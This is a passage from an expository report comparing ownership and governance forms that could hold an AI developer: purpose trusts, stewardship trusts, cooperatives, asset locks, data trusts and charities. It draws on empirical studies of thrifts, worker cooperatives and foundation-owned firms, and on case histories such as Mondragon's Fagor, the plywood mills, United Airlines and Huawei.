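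The trust's founders can narrow the list further. Under the Delaware General Assembly's *HB 103* (2025), the trust's terms may give one person the exclusive right to enforce it. That person is a fiduciary, meaning someone with a legal duty to act loyally for the trust, but the terms may remove that duty. On a plain reading, founders could make a friend the only enforcer and free them from this duty. The trustees would still have obligations, but only the friend could sue to enforce them.

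While the creator of a Delaware purpose trust is alive, the people involved can agree to change it without a judge, but each serving enforcer must consent or state in writing that they don't object, unless the trust's terms provide otherwise. The Court of Chancery also has some power to modify or end a purpose trust in line with its creator's purposes, but again the trust's own terms prevail (Delaware Code, 2023). Almost every protection in Delaware law is therefore a default that the founders can remove, so it's hard to tell from the statute alone how accountable a particular trust is.

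Oregon's law prescribes more. Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 2598* (2019) created the stewardship trust, designed to own a business, and divided power among three roles:

- The trustee holds the shares and must normally follow the committee's directions, but not if they are plainly contrary to the trust's terms.
- The stewardship committee, with at least three members, votes the shares and so chooses the company's directors.
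- The enforcer protects the purpose, can go to court, and receives a report from the committee at least once a year.

No one can hold more than one of the roles of trustee, enforcer and committee member. Gary, who helped to draft the law, says that employees, farmers, customers, community allies and investors each elect members of the equivalent committee at Organically Grown Company, a produce distributor whose trust is in Delaware. An AI developer could similarly give committee seats to groups outside the company, which no PBC rule requires.

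A weak point in Oregon's design is that a majority of the committee can dismiss the enforcer without giving a reason, unless the trust's terms forbid it. On a committee of three, two members could dismiss the person whose job is to check them. They can't choose the replacement unless the terms allow it, so founders who want a real check should leave that choice to someone outside the committee.

The trust may also be less permanent than it sounds. Oregon lets a stewardship trust last forever, but the committee and the enforcers can end it if they all agree. With a committee of three and one enforcer, that takes four people, so whether the trust lasts depends more on who is chosen for those roles than on its being legally perpetual. The rule is still useful because a purpose written in 2026 may fit badly in 2050.

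Both states removed a risk in many older purpose-trust laws, which let a court take away property that the trust's purpose doesn't need. Gary recalls that a court used a similar rule to cut the hotel owner Leona Helmsley's trust for her dog from $10 million to $2 million. If a court could do the same to a trust holding an AI developer's controlling shares, the trust might lose control of the company.

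### Cooperatives and asset locks

In a cooperative, the members do most of the enforcing. They elect the board and must approve any rule change or conversion, normally with one vote each. A British cooperative society, for example, can become an ordinary company only if at least half of the members vote and three-quarters of those voting agree. These powers protect members against managers, but not against other members who want to sell. If 1,000 members have built up £50 million of reserves, a sale could bring each of them £50,000 on top of what they paid in.

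Italian law takes away most of that gain. Cooperatives must put at least 30% of each year's surplus into a legal reserve and pay 3% into a fund that develops other cooperatives. To get the full tax advantages, they must make their reserves indivisible, so members can't share them out even when the cooperative closes. If it converts into an ordinary company, members can keep the capital they paid in, but the accumulated wealth goes to a cooperative development fund. Inspectors from the government or from cooperative federations check the books, so enforcement doesn't depend entirely on members who might want the money.

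In Britain, community benefit societies, which are member-run businesses that must serve the wider community, can adopt a similar statutory lock. Once a society adopts it, the members can't remove it. If the society closes, its remaining assets must go to another body with a comparable lock or to a charity. The Financial Conduct Authority, which registers these societies, can act against one that breaks the rules.

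An asset lock protects a cooperative's wealth and therefore, indirectly, its independence. It puts few limits on what the cooperative does while it is running, so the members of an asset-locked AI developer could still vote to release a dangerous model.

### Germany's proposed company with locked assets

Germany may combine a cooperative's voting rules with steward ownership. In *Rahmenkonzept für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026), Germany's justice and finance ministries proposed a new type of company. Deloitte Legal translates its name as "company with asset lock" in *The company with asset lock (Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen)*. The company would have to keep all its profits. Departing members would get back at most what they had put in, and anything left after a liquidation would go to another company of the same type or to the state.

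Nobody could undo the lock by changing the company's rules or converting it into another type of German company. The plan also blocks the obvious ways around the lock. Managers could not receive performance bonuses, and lenders could not charge interest that depended on profits. Members could not sell or bequeath their places, so an investor could not buy up the company.

Members would normally have one vote each, but a founder who brings in an existing business could keep extra votes or a veto. That exception could put a company back under one person's control, even though that person could not profit from a sale. The associations that audit German cooperatives would check compliance with the lock by looking at where the money went, not at whether the company's products were safe. The ministries acknowledged that they still had to discuss how to supervise the managers continuously.

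Financing is the greater obstacle for a frontier developer, which could borrow at ordinary rates but could not offer investors a share of its growth. The German lawyers' association (Deutscher Anwaltverein) likewise objected in *Bedenken und Forderungen zum Rahmenkonzept zur Einführung einer Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026) that the form would make financing harder, and it warned about the dangers of an eternal guarantee. A family firm with steady profits could accept those limits much more easily.

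The proposal had not become law by early November 2026. The previous government had similar plans but never carried them out, according to PwC Deutschland's *Update zur Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026). In July, the Greens' motion *Neue Rechtsform „Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen“ praxistauglich gestalten und zügig einführen* (Beck, Tesfaiesus and colleagues, 2026) called on the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, to have the form introduced quickly. On 3 November, the press release *Neue Rechtsform für Unternehmensnachfolge* (2026) still described the form as a government plan and cited the ministries' concept rather than a bill. The Bundestag does have a bill to modernise cooperative law, particularly for digital dealings, according to Hausding's *Regierung plant Modernisierung des Genossenschaftsrechts* (2026). The coalition had promised that reform alongside the new company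 form.

### Why data is an awkward thing to hold in trust

A trust must hold property, and data is hard to treat as property. A trustee can keep other people out of a house, but can do little about the copies of a medical record held by the hospital, the insurer and anyone who has scraped them from the internet. English courts have generally refused to treat information itself as property. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a student who had obtained an exam paper in advance was not guilty of stealing the information in it. Data also often concerns several people, since a message has a sender and a recipient, and one person's DNA test reveals something about their relatives.

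A data trust can hold other things instead. Copyright is property, so writers could transfer theirs to trustees, who could then license it or sue a developer for infringement. Contracts are another option. A hospital could give a developer access to its records for cancer research only, and sue if the developer broke the agreement. But a contract binds only those who signed it, so the hospital couldn't enforce it against another developer that got the same data elsewhere.

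Data protection law applies even to companies that haven't signed an agreement. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to see their personal data and, in certain circumstances, to have it erased, to move it elsewhere or to object to its use. People can't permanently sign these rights away to a trustee. They can authorise a nonprofit organisation to bring complaints and court cases for them, and California lets them appoint an agent to request deletion, but they can later withdraw these permissions. A data trust built on them is therefore more like a union whose members may leave than a trust that owns shares.

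Even a successful erasure request may come too late, because deleting a record from a dataset doesn't delete what a model has already learned from it.

### Charities and the attorney general

The people a charity helps are often too many or too scattered to sue, so the law lets a public official sue instead. In most American states this is the attorney general, the state's chief law officer, who is usually elected. Gary explains that a charity's benefit to the public justifies public enforcement. Public officials normally don't enforce a purpose trust that isn't charitable, even if its founders hope it will benefit humanity.

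The attorney general can demand information from a charity, and can ask a court to remove its trustees, recover misused money or stop a transaction. In Oregon the attorney general has the legal rights of a beneficiary in any charitable trust run mainly from the state, and can object to a private agreement to change the trust's terms. Donors and members of the public generally can't bring these cases, although some states let a charity's own directors sue or let the attorney general authorise someone else to do so.

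These powers can determine who owns a company. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court in 2002 to stop a charitable trust from selling the chocolate maker Hershey, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware won written commitments from OpenAI before its 2025 reorganisation. Delaware law also bars nonprofit corporations without shares from merging with a PBC. A nonprofit can still transfer its business to a PBC in other ways, and in those cases the attorney general is the main safeguard.

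Ownership by a charity is the only arrangement described here in which a public official can go to court to enforce an owner's purpose on behalf of the public as a whole. But enforcement depends heavily on the attorney general, who has many other duties, may have few staff who understand AI, and must think about the next election. The power also covers only the charity's use of its assets and its loyalty to its purpose, so an attorney general who disagreed with a charity's honest judgement that a model was safe would have a difficult case.

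### The forms compared

The table gives the usual position. A company's certificate or a trust's terms can change many of the entries.

| Form | Who can sue over the purpose | Who can amend the rules | Who can sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation (Delaware) | Shareholders with 2% or, if listed, $2 million of shares if less | The board and a majority of the votes | The board and a majority of the votes |
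| Purpose trust (Delaware) | The enforcer | The creator, trustees and enforcers by agreement, or a court | The trustees, if the terms allow it |
| Stewardship trust (Oregon) | The enforcer | The committee and enforcers, unanimously | The trustee, on the committee's direction |
| Cooperative with an asset lock (Italy, UK) | Members, and public authorities for the lock | Members, except for a permanent lock | Members, who can't share out the locked wealth |
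| Company with asset lock (Germany, proposed) | Not yet settled; auditors check the lock | Members, except for the lock | The company, which must keep the proceeds |
| Data trust | People whose data it is, bodies they authorise, and parties to its contracts | Whoever its contracts name | Nobody can sell a person's data protection rights |
| Charity | The attorney general, and sometimes its directors | The board, sometimes with official or court approval | The board, often under the attorney general's supervision |

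The statutes don't show whether anyone uses these powers. The first ruling on the duties of PBC directors came thirteen years after Delaware created the PBC. Perhaps boards balanced competing interests well and gave nobody reason to sue, or perhaps no shareholder thought a case was worth the cost.

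## Statistical studies of cooperatives, foundation-owned firms and benefit corporations

Economists have compared large numbers of cooperatives, mutuals and foundation-owned firms with ordinary companies to find out whether ownership changes how companies behave. Their main difficulty is separating the effect of ownership from the effects of other traits that make a company more likely to have that form of ownership.

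Companies choose their ownership form, so those with different forms may have differed before they chose, a problem economists call selection bias. If mainly cautious founders give their companies to foundations, foundation-owned companies will look cautious even if the foundations do nothing to make them so.

Survivor bias arises when a sample leaves out the firms that closed. Suppose 100 cooperatives and 100 ordinary firms open, and half of each group is badly run. All the badly run cooperatives close, but only half of the badly run ordinary firms do. A researcher who surveys both groups ten years later finds 50 cooperatives, all well run, and 75 ordinary firms, a third of them badly run. The cooperatives seem better run, although the two groups started out the same.

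### Savings banks with and without shareholders

The closest parallel to the AI problem comes from American thrifts, savings institutions that lend mainly for housing. Some, called stock thrifts, are owned by shareholders. The rest are mutual thrifts, which have no shareholders and whose retained profits belong in principle to their depositors. Both kinds follow the same regulations, so they are unusually easy to compare.

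Government deposit insurance lets a thrift's owners gamble partly with other people's money. Suppose a thrift with $5 million of its own capital can make a bet that is equally likely to gain $20 million or lose $30 million. On average the bet loses $5 million. But the shareholders either gain $20 million or lose their $5 million, so they gain $7.5 million on average, and the deposit insurer pays the other $25 million if the bet fails. The managers of a mutual thrift have no shares that would rise if the bet paid off, and they would lose their jobs if the thrift failed. Limited liability puts an AI developer's owners in a similar position to the thrift's shareholders.

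Esty's *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry* (1997) covers thrifts between 1982 and 1988, when many were in crisis. Profits varied more at stock thrifts than at mutuals. Mutuals that converted to stock ownership also moved more money into risky assets, and their profits became more variable. The evidence from conversions is more persuasive because it concerns institutions that changed owners. In *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (1997), Esty compared two thrifts that had been similar until 1983. One adopted a riskier strategy only after converting to stock ownership, and it paid its controlling shareholders large sums before it failed.

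Thrifts that converted from mutual to shareholder ownership took more of some risks and less of others. In *Hedging and Coordinated Risk Management*, Schrand and Unal (1998) followed 81 thrifts that converted between 1984 and 1988. Compared with existing stock thrifts, they reduced their exposure to changes in interest rates, from which they had no reason to expect a profit. They also took on more credit risk, the risk that borrowers won't repay, where their knowledge of local borrowers gave them an advantage. The shift was larger where managers held more shares. In New England, Katerina Simons of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston found that converted thrifts had earlier and heavier loan losses than mutuals when the 1980s boom ended. Some before-and-after comparisons, however, find no significant change.

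Selection bias is a serious problem for the studies of the 1980s. Crofton, Dopico and Wilcox report in *Conversions and Capital of Mutual Thrifts* that the mutuals that converted between the mid-1970s and the early 1990s were short of capital and needed to raise it. Thrifts in trouble, or with plans to expand, might have taken more risk regardless of who owned them.

*Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust* (Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger, 2025) covers 1,160 thrifts, 743 of them mutuals, that each had less than $10 billion of assets at the end of 2006. Over the next seven years, 2.3% of the mutuals and 11.5% of the stock thrifts failed.

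Some of that gap had other causes. Balla and colleagues adjusted for each thrift's capital, earnings and loans, and for local unemployment and house prices. They estimated that a thrift with average characteristics had about a 2.5% chance of failure. Treating all the mutuals as stock thrifts raised that estimate by 1.9 percentage points. But the adjustment may also remove part of the effect of ownership, because owners influence which loans a thrift makes.

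Loans to property developers for construction and land were the only type of lending that predicted failure. Between 2001 and 2006, stock thrifts increased the share of their assets in these loans by 1.8 percentage points more than mutuals did. Among thrifts under the main federal regulator, 55 stock thrifts but only three mutuals had more than a fifth of their assets in such loans by 2006. Sixteen of those stock thrifts failed.

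Balla and colleagues also checked whether thrifts that had disappeared biased the results. Of the 1,344 thrifts operating at the end of 2001, 221 were gone five years later, mostly through takeovers, and most of those were stock thrifts. After a statistical correction, mutuals' construction lending and total assets still grew less, but mutuals no longer had an advantage on a third measure, which compares a thrift's capital and earnings with how much those earnings fluctuate. On balance, the evidence that mutuals take less risk is good, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

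Members of mutual thrifts did little to make them safer. Depositors typically either don't vote or sign their votes over to management, and managers are hard to remove unless the thrift is failing. At some mutual savings banks, the trustees choose their own successors. Mutuals therefore do badly on the first accountability question, who can stop or replace management. They were still safer, probably because nobody in charge stood to profit from risky bets. Hansmann made a similar point about life insurers whose policyholders owned them in name only.

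For an AI developer, this suggests that what the people in control can earn may matter more than which group has the votes. A trustee without shares has financial incentives similar to those of a mutual's manager. But wanting to keep their jobs discourages managers only from taking risks that threaten the institution itself. Enough bad loans will destroy a thrift, whereas a model that helps someone attack a hospital might leave its developer financially healthy. Managers who worry about their company's survival could even release a model too early if a rival were about to overtake them.

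Since 1987, American law has let a mutual holding company sell a minority stake in a thrift to outside investors and keep the rest. Balla and colleagues identified 67 thrifts that had done this by 2006. The typical one had grown faster than other mutuals, held less capital and lent more to property developers, yet only one of the 67 failed. With so few cases, the underlying failure rate could plausibly have been as high as about 8%, which is still below the rate for stock thrifts. These hybrid thrifts are the nearest financial equivalent to OpenAI and Anthropic, which raise money from investors who don't control the board. However, a hybrid thrift can pay its managers in shares, as AI developers pay their staff, and this restores some of the incentive to gamble.

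Mutuals have limited access to capital because, without outside investors, they grow mostly by keeping their profits. They may also stay badly run for longer. The evidence on efficiency is mixed. Work by Loretta Mester, summarised by Balla and colleagues, found that California's mutuals were inefficient in 1982, but that by 1991 stock thrifts were the less efficient group on average. All of the thrifts in the 2025 study were far smaller than a frontier AI developer.

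### Pay, jobs and survival in worker cooperatives

Research on worker cooperatives has mostly covered pay, jobs, productivity and survival. It can help show whether a cooperatively owned AI developer would last, but it offers little evidence about whether the developer would be careful.

The plywood industry of the American Northwest was well suited to comparing cooperatives with ordinary mills because both made the same product side by side. Craig and Pencavel (1992), in *The Behavior of Worker Cooperatives*, found that when business conditions changed, the cooperatives were more inclined to adjust pay than employment. Craig and Pencavel (1995) compared the cooperatives' productivity with that of unionised and non-union mills. Pencavel later used twenty years of data from about forty mills and found the cooperatives generally more productive, according to the review *John Pencavel, Worker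 Participation* (2004). Data from about forty mills in one declining industry provide only limited evidence about other industries.

Italian data show a similar pattern in pay and jobs. *Wages, Employment, and Capital in Capitalist and Worker-Owned Firms* (Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi, 2006) compared about 2,000 cooperatives with more than 150,000 ordinary workplaces between 1982 and 1994. Wages were 14% lower in the cooperatives and fluctuated more, while employment fluctuated less. Because the data followed the same firms and people over time, the economists could allow for fixed differences between them, such as a worker's ability. But workers were not randomly assigned to cooperatives, and people who value security or a say in running the firm may accept lower pay to work in one. Italian cooperatives also had tax advantages and were exempt from the minimum pay rates in union agreements.

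A cooperative AI developer that delayed a model would probably cut everyone's pay in response to the lost revenue. It could then keep its staff, but every voting member would have a personal reason to oppose the delay.

Survival rates bear on whether worker-run firms are rare because they are inefficient, as Pejovich thought, or because they are hard to found, as Olsen thought. Burdín (2013), in *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?*, followed 223 worker-managed firms and about 28,900 conventional ones in Uruguay between 1997 and 2009. About 40% of the worker-managed firms closed, compared with 53% of the others. To limit survivor bias, he left out firms that were already operating when the records began, since their weaker contemporaries might have closed earlier.

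The raw comparison is biased in favor of cooperatives. Uruguayan law requires them to have at least six members, whereas most of the conventional firms had fewer than six workers, and very small firms close more often. Cooperatives also pay less payroll tax. Burdín therefore excluded the smallest firms and adjusted for tax, and still found that a worker-managed firm's risk of closing at any given age was 29% lower than a conventional firm's. He couldn't tell why a firm had closed, so he may have counted successful firms bought by other companies as failures, although he thought such cases were rare.

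This favours Olsen's explanation, but the advantage came from services, where the risk was 46% lower. Burdín found no significant difference in manufacturing and transport. He noted that service firms need less physical capital, and theory expects worker control to do best in such firms. A frontier AI developer is at the other extreme because it needs an enormous amount of computing power.

The broadest comparison of productivity uses French data. In *Productivity, Capital and Labor in Labor-Managed and Conventional Firms*, Fakhfakh, Pérotin and Gago (2011) studied about 7,000 firms a year, some 500 of them worker cooperatives, from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. For each industry, they estimated how much a firm should produce from its capital and workforce. Cooperatives and conventional firms were about equally productive in most industries. With the more robust of their methods, cooperatives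 were 18% more productive in paper and wood and 7% more productive in printing and publishing.

A study of French firms estimated how much cooperatives and conventional firms would each produce if they kept their own capital and workers but organised production as the other group did. In several industries, conventional firms would have produced more by working the way cooperatives did. The cooperatives' capital grew at least as fast as that of conventional firms, which is hard to reconcile with the underinvestment that the horizon problem predicts. French law requires cooperatives to put part of their profits into reserves that members can't divide, which may have prevented the problem.

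French law also reduces one kind of selection bias. Cooperatives can hardly ever become conventional firms, so the most successful ones don't sell out and drop from the sample. But founders still choose whether to start a cooperative, which leaves another source of selection bias. Fakhfakh and colleagues also had to leave out industries with no cooperatives, including pharmaceuticals and aeronautics. Those are among the industries most like frontier AI in their need for research and capital, and the absence of cooperatives from them may itself be informative.

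In *Buying Out the Means of Production*, Benveniste (2025) dealt with selection more directly by studying Italian workers who bought their employers' businesses, usually when those businesses were in trouble. He matched 26 buyouts with 92 similar firms that were also restructuring but kept conventional owners. Weekly wages at the buyouts fell by 9.3% relative to the comparison firms. When he added an estimate of the workers' share of profits, he found no clear difference in average pay. Sales per worker fell, but he found no clear evidence that value added per worker did.

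The buyouts initially employed about 35% fewer people than the comparison firms, but the gap closed within three years. Benveniste attributed the initial gap mainly to people who chose to leave, and they had been better paid than those who left the comparison firms. Pay near the top of the scale fell by about 11%, even after counting estimated profit shares. An AI developer that became a cooperative could therefore lose the researchers whom rivals most want to hire. The evidence comes from only 26 firms, about half of the buyouts he had hoped to match. Workers willing to put their savings into a failing employer may also be unusually committed to it.

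### Companies under foundations

Denmark has enough industrial foundations for statistical work. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared Danish foundation-owned companies with companies under other owners. Foundations were more stable owners, and their companies replaced managers less often, borrowed less, survived longer and scored higher on an index of long-term finance, investment and employment.

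A long horizon could make a company take distant dangers more seriously. Thomsen and colleagues cite evidence that American managers discount the future at about twice their company's cost of capital. A loss of $100 million in twenty years counts as about $5 million today at a discount rate of 16% a year, and about $21 million at 8%. But a lower discount rate changes the company's decision only if it expects to bear the loss itself, and much of the harm from an AI system might fall on others.

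Low debt may be the most useful of these findings for AI, because a company that owes little can more easily delay a product. Frontier developers, whoever owns them, have given up much of that freedom through their computing leases. The low turnover of managers is harder to interpret. Foundations may be patient owners who let good managers finish their work, or they may be too slow to dismiss bad ones. The difference is central to accountability, but counts of departures can't distinguish the two explanations.

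Selection bias could explain much of this stability. A founder may be more likely to set up a foundation for a company that is already stable and profitable, and such a company would probably have survived under other owners. Foundation charters also typically make keeping the company the main objective, which accounts for some of the stability. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed in a *Corrigendum* that their project had received money from nine industrial foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation. This makes replication by researchers with other funding more valuable, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

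The review *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023) concludes that foundation ownership is financially sustainable and that foundation-owned companies pay well and dismiss employees less often. It also notes that success requires good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted". Average results across many foundations are therefore a poor guide to how a single new one will perform.

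### The difficulty of testing benefit corporations

Less data is available on public benefit corporations (PBCs). The form is still young and few PBCs are listed, so most don't publish the accounts that a detailed comparison would need. Selection bias is also likely to be strong, because founders who already care about a social purpose are the most likely to adopt the form, and they would probably have run an ordinary company differently from other founders.

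Venture capital investors choose which PBCs to fund, so a comparison of well-funded PBCs with other start-ups would partly reflect investors' preferences. Evidence that investors fund PBCs would show that the form doesn't deter them, but not that directors give up profit for the public benefit. Investors might accept the form because they expect it to change little.

Following companies that adopt or abandon the status would be a better test, much as Esty followed thrifts that converted. Delaware's looser conversion rules should eventually provide more cases. Researchers would still have to account for why each company switched, since one that drops its PBC status may already have decided to put profit first.

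### Harm too rare to count

None of these studies measures whether an ownership form keeps a company from doing rare, severe harm to outsiders. The thrift studies come closest, because a deposit insurer bears much of the cost when a thrift fails, but the 2025 study could detect a difference only because 65 thrifts had failed.

Suppose AI developers under ordinary owners had a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and another form of ownership halved that chance. Researchers would need about 4,700 company-years of data for each form of ownership to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. With five developers under each form, collecting that much data would take more than 900 years.

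Researchers can instead measure the risks that companies take before anything goes wrong, as Balla and colleagues did with construction lending. For AI developers, they could record how long each company tests a model, how often it delays a release on safety grounds, and whether it releases models over its own safety team's objections. Outsiders would need access to much of this information, and a company might describe a commercial delay as a safety precaution. It would be harder still to establish which of these measures are signs of danger. Economists know that construction loans were dangerous because so many of the thrifts that made them failed, but there is no comparable record of AI disasters.

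## Case histories of worker-owned companies

Statistics can show that worker cooperatives survive, but it takes case histories to show how their members treat a failing manager or what they do when selling the company would make them rich. Four of the best-known cases are the Mondragon cooperatives in Spain's Basque Country, the plywood mills of the American Northwest, United Airlines, and Huawei, a Chinese technology company that builds AI chips and models.

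The best-known worker-owned companies became famous because they grew very large or failed in public, so they are a poor sample of worker-owned companies in general. Third Bit's *Cooperatives*, a blog post, lists Mondragon among several huge cooperatives and calls the claim that such structures can't work at scale "simply false". One large success refutes that claim, but it doesn't show how many cooperatives tried to grow and failed. Famous failures can also mislead. Mondragon's best-known company went bankrupt in late 2013, but 1,907 Spanish firms had filed for bankruptcy in the third quarter of that year alone, according to The Local's *Manufacturing giant files for bankruptcy* (2013).

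### How Mondragon works

Mondragon dates from 1956 and grew out of a small stove maker, later called Fagor Electrodomésticos. Each member of a Mondragon cooperative has one vote in its general assembly. The members elect a governing council from among themselves, and the council appoints the chief executive. They also elect a social council, which advises on matters such as job security and overtime but can't overrule the governing council. The largest decisions, including acquisitions and pay cuts, go to the assembly, according to the Great Transition Initiative.

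The highest-paid managers at the Mondragon group earn at most six times as much as the lowest-paid workers, according to the overview *Mondragon*. Like the managers of a mutual thrift, these managers have little to gain personally from a risky bet.

The cooperatives also insure one another, as Elster thought a cluster of them could. Arando and Arenaza Bengoa (2018), in *Inter-Cooperation Mechanisms in Mondragon*, describe several forms of support. Each cooperative pays 10% of its annual profits into a central fund for large projects and for cooperatives in trouble. Industrial cooperatives pay another 2% of their gross surplus into a fund that can cover up to half of a cooperative's losses. In Fagor's regional group, profitable cooperatives also shared between 15% and 35% of their profits with those making losses. Lagun Aro, a welfare body, moves surplus members to other cooperatives and pays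 those still waiting for a place 80% of their usual pay for up to two years.

Many people who work for Mondragon are not members and have no vote. The group limits temporary workers to 20% of the workforce, but its expansion abroad added far more non-members. By 2023, its industrial cooperatives managed more than 100 foreign subsidiaries, which are ordinary companies with wage workers. Fagor, one of Mondragon's cooperatives, bought the French appliance maker Brandt in 2005, which gave it about 11,000 workers in six countries. The Fagor group employed about 5,700 people in 2012 but had fewer than 1,900 members when it closed the next year, so roughly two-thirds of its workers had no say in who managed them.

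### The failure of Fagor

Fagor borrowed heavily to buy Brandt for €162 million. Its debts reached 81% of its assets, well above the 60% normally considered the limit. For two years the purchase seemed to be working. Then Spain's housing market collapsed, fewer people bought new kitchens, and Asian manufacturers undercut Fagor's prices. Sales fell by a third between 2007 and 2012, while debt rose to 97% of assets. Competitors moved production to cheaper countries, but Fagor kept 65% to 70% of its production in expensive ones.

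Mondragon's other cooperatives paid to keep Fagor operating. Mondragon's central funds supplied €300 million in capital, loans and guarantees, and members of neighbouring cooperatives cut their pay by around 10%. One executive estimated each member's contribution at between €15,000 and €26,000. In May 2013 Mondragon's congress approved a new fund to back a further €70 million loan. That autumn Fagor asked for €170 million more, and Mondragon refused, according to NCEO's *Mondragon's Fagor Cooperative Declares Bankruptcy*. Mondragon said the money "would not guarantee" Fagor's future, The Local reported. Fagor filed for bankruptcy in November.

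The decisive check on Fagor's managers came late, from other cooperatives with their own money at stake. Fagor's elected bodies had been a weaker check. Arando and Arenaza Bengoa report that the governing and social councils in several cases failed to act with the rigour the crisis demanded, and that Mondragon's aid may have hidden from members how serious things were. Mondragon had few ways to attach conditions to that aid, so it could either keep paying or let the company collapse. It later considered bringing outside experts onto governing councils as advisers.

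Accounts differ on how far worker ownership caused Fagor's failure. Arando and Arenaza Bengoa mainly blame the market, but the people they interviewed worked in Mondragon's human resources department. An observer quoted by Euro2day blamed managers who failed to innovate, and compared Fagor to Kodak. The University of the Basque Country's *Human resources policies influenced the failure of Fagor Electrodomésticos* describes a study, based on 25 interviews, which found that personnel policies worsened Fagor's problems and hampered its rescue but were not the main cause. These explanations are compatible, and together they suggest that worker ownership slowed Fagor's response to a crisis that had other causes.

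The members fared better than most people who lose their jobs in a bankruptcy, though they lost savings they had put into Fagor. By the end of 2016, 1,012 of the 1,895 had jobs in other cooperatives, 526 had retired early, and 212 worked for the company that bought Fagor's former facilities. An overseer can refuse more easily when the people who would suffer can find other work or retire. An AI developer that belonged to a similar group could stop a project with less harm to its staff, but the group's other companies would need to be very rich.

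### How the plywood cooperatives ended

In 1921 the founders of Olympia Veneer, the first plywood cooperative, adopted by-laws requiring every worker to be a shareholder and every shareholder to own exactly one share. *Plywood in Retrospect* (Perkins, 1969), a history based partly on the company's minute books, shows that neither rule lasted long. Some members wanted their money back within a year. The company bought their shares and began hiring workers without shares as early as 1922. By 1927 members held up to four shares each. In 1936 the remaining 70 or so shareholders voted themselves a Christmas dividend of nearly $250,000, or more than $3,000 each on average.

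The founders took equality seriously and paid the man who swept the mill the same as its president. But nobody outside the membership could enforce the by-laws, so they lasted only as long as members wanted to keep them. The last members sold out to the United States Plywood Corporation in 1954 (Pencavel, 2018, *Worker Cooperatives*).

The members owned the mill but didn't know how to run it, so they hired an experienced superintendent, Bill Bailey. He told them not to start a new sanding machine until he was there. A few shareholders tried it anyway, and it threw a panel at one of them and nearly put him in hospital. Perkins writes that they seldom questioned Bailey's orders after that. Bailey worked for the members, but they depended on his judgement, much as the overseers of an AI developer depend on its engineers.

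Members of later mills faced a similar temptation to sell. Craig and Pencavel found that membership had been extremely profitable. Expensive shares deter new workers, as Ellerman warned, but a large company can afford to buy out every member at once. An introduction later added to *America's Worker-Owned Plywood Firms* (1974) reports that larger firms absorbed some of the 18 mills that existed in 1974. Several others closed when their owners reached retirement age.

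In the mills that Craig and Pencavel studied in 1995, however, virtually all the owners worked in the mill and most of the workers were owners, so hired labour had not taken over everywhere. Pencavel notes that logs became much more expensive between the 1950s and the 1990s, while the price of plywood hardly changed. The industry moved to the American South, and many conventional mills in the Northwest closed too. The ownership rules help to explain why Olympia's members sold, but they explain less well why the other cooperatives disappeared.

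### Board seats and vetoes at United Airlines

In 1994 three groups of workers at United Airlines accepted pay cuts in return for 55% of the company. They held the shares through an employee stock ownership plan, which puts shares into workers' retirement accounts. Pilots and machinists gave up roughly 12% to 15% of their pay, and non-union staff gave up 8.25%, according to *United Airlines* (Kochan, 1999).

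United's workers held a 55% stake, which would normally be enough to elect the whole board, but they got three of the twelve seats, one for each group of workers. They also had a joint say with the chief executive in choosing four independent directors. They could veto the choice of chairman and any merger, according to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (2002).

The Christian Science Monitor's *If United Succeeds, Others May Follow* reported that United's 17,500 flight attendants, out of a workforce of 75,500, had not endorsed the plan. They never joined it. Non-union staff became owners and took the pay cut without a vote on the plan or a representative in the negotiations. The pilots' union wanted influence over strategy, while the machinists' union mainly wanted secure jobs.

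The main quarrel in 1997 was between workers and managers, although Hansmann's theory predicts trouble among owners with such varied interests. A formula in the plan had given the top 600 executives large bonuses while workers were still living with their pay cuts. The pilots voted four to one against a proposed pay rise of 2% to 3% a year. Their union leader, who also sat on the board, then announced the pilots would stop cooperating with management on joint projects. Kochan found little evidence that workers had gained more say in their daily work.

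United's employees did have power over who led the company. In 1998 the chief operating officer resigned after the board indicated that he had lost the unions' support and would not become chief executive. NCEO's *United's Bankruptcy Flirtation and Employee Ownership* argues that employees never ran United, and that their power may have changed a board decision only once, by delaying a merger with USAir. The 1998 resignation suggests that NCEO understates their influence, although it does not show that employees managed the airline.

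United filed for bankruptcy in December 2002. Salon (2002) listed a weak economy, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and competition from low-cost airlines among the possible reasons. *The United Airline Bankruptcy and the Future of Employee Ownership* blames flaws in the share plan and a lack of supporting institutions. It argues that the bankruptcy does not prove that employee ownership must fail, just as Enron's collapse does not prove that large public companies must fail.

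The workers' seats and vetoes depended on their owning at least 20% of the stock. Kochan had expected them to stay above that level until about 2019. But in March 2003 a bank trustee sold enough of their shares, by then worth a fraction of their original value, to take them below it, and the vetoes ended, according to FlightGlobal. The workers therefore lost their formal power during a bankruptcy, when they had a great deal at stake. The OpenAI Foundation's powers under its special share don't depend on a minimum stake of this kind.

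### Profits without control at Huawei

Huawei says in its *Corporate Fact Sheet* that 169,054 current and retired employees own the whole company, and that its founder, Ren Zhengfei, holds nearly 0.59% of the capital. Huawei made a profit of 68 billion yuan in 2025. If it had paid all of that out, the average holder would have received about 400,000 yuan.

Balding and Clarke (2019), in *Who Owns Huawei?*, examined what these employees hold. The parent company that owns Huawei's operating company had two registered shareholders, Ren with about 1% and a trade union committee with the rest. Employees held "virtual" shares, which are contracts entitling them to part of the profits. They couldn't sell these shares to anyone else, and normally had to give them up for a payment when they left. Balding and Clarke concluded that Huawei was "neither employee-owned nor employee-governed".

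They also pointed out that Chinese trade unions answer to higher union bodies under the Communist Party, and that a dissolved union's assets go to those bodies. If Huawei's committee worked like an ordinary Chinese union, they argued, the company would in effect belong to the state.

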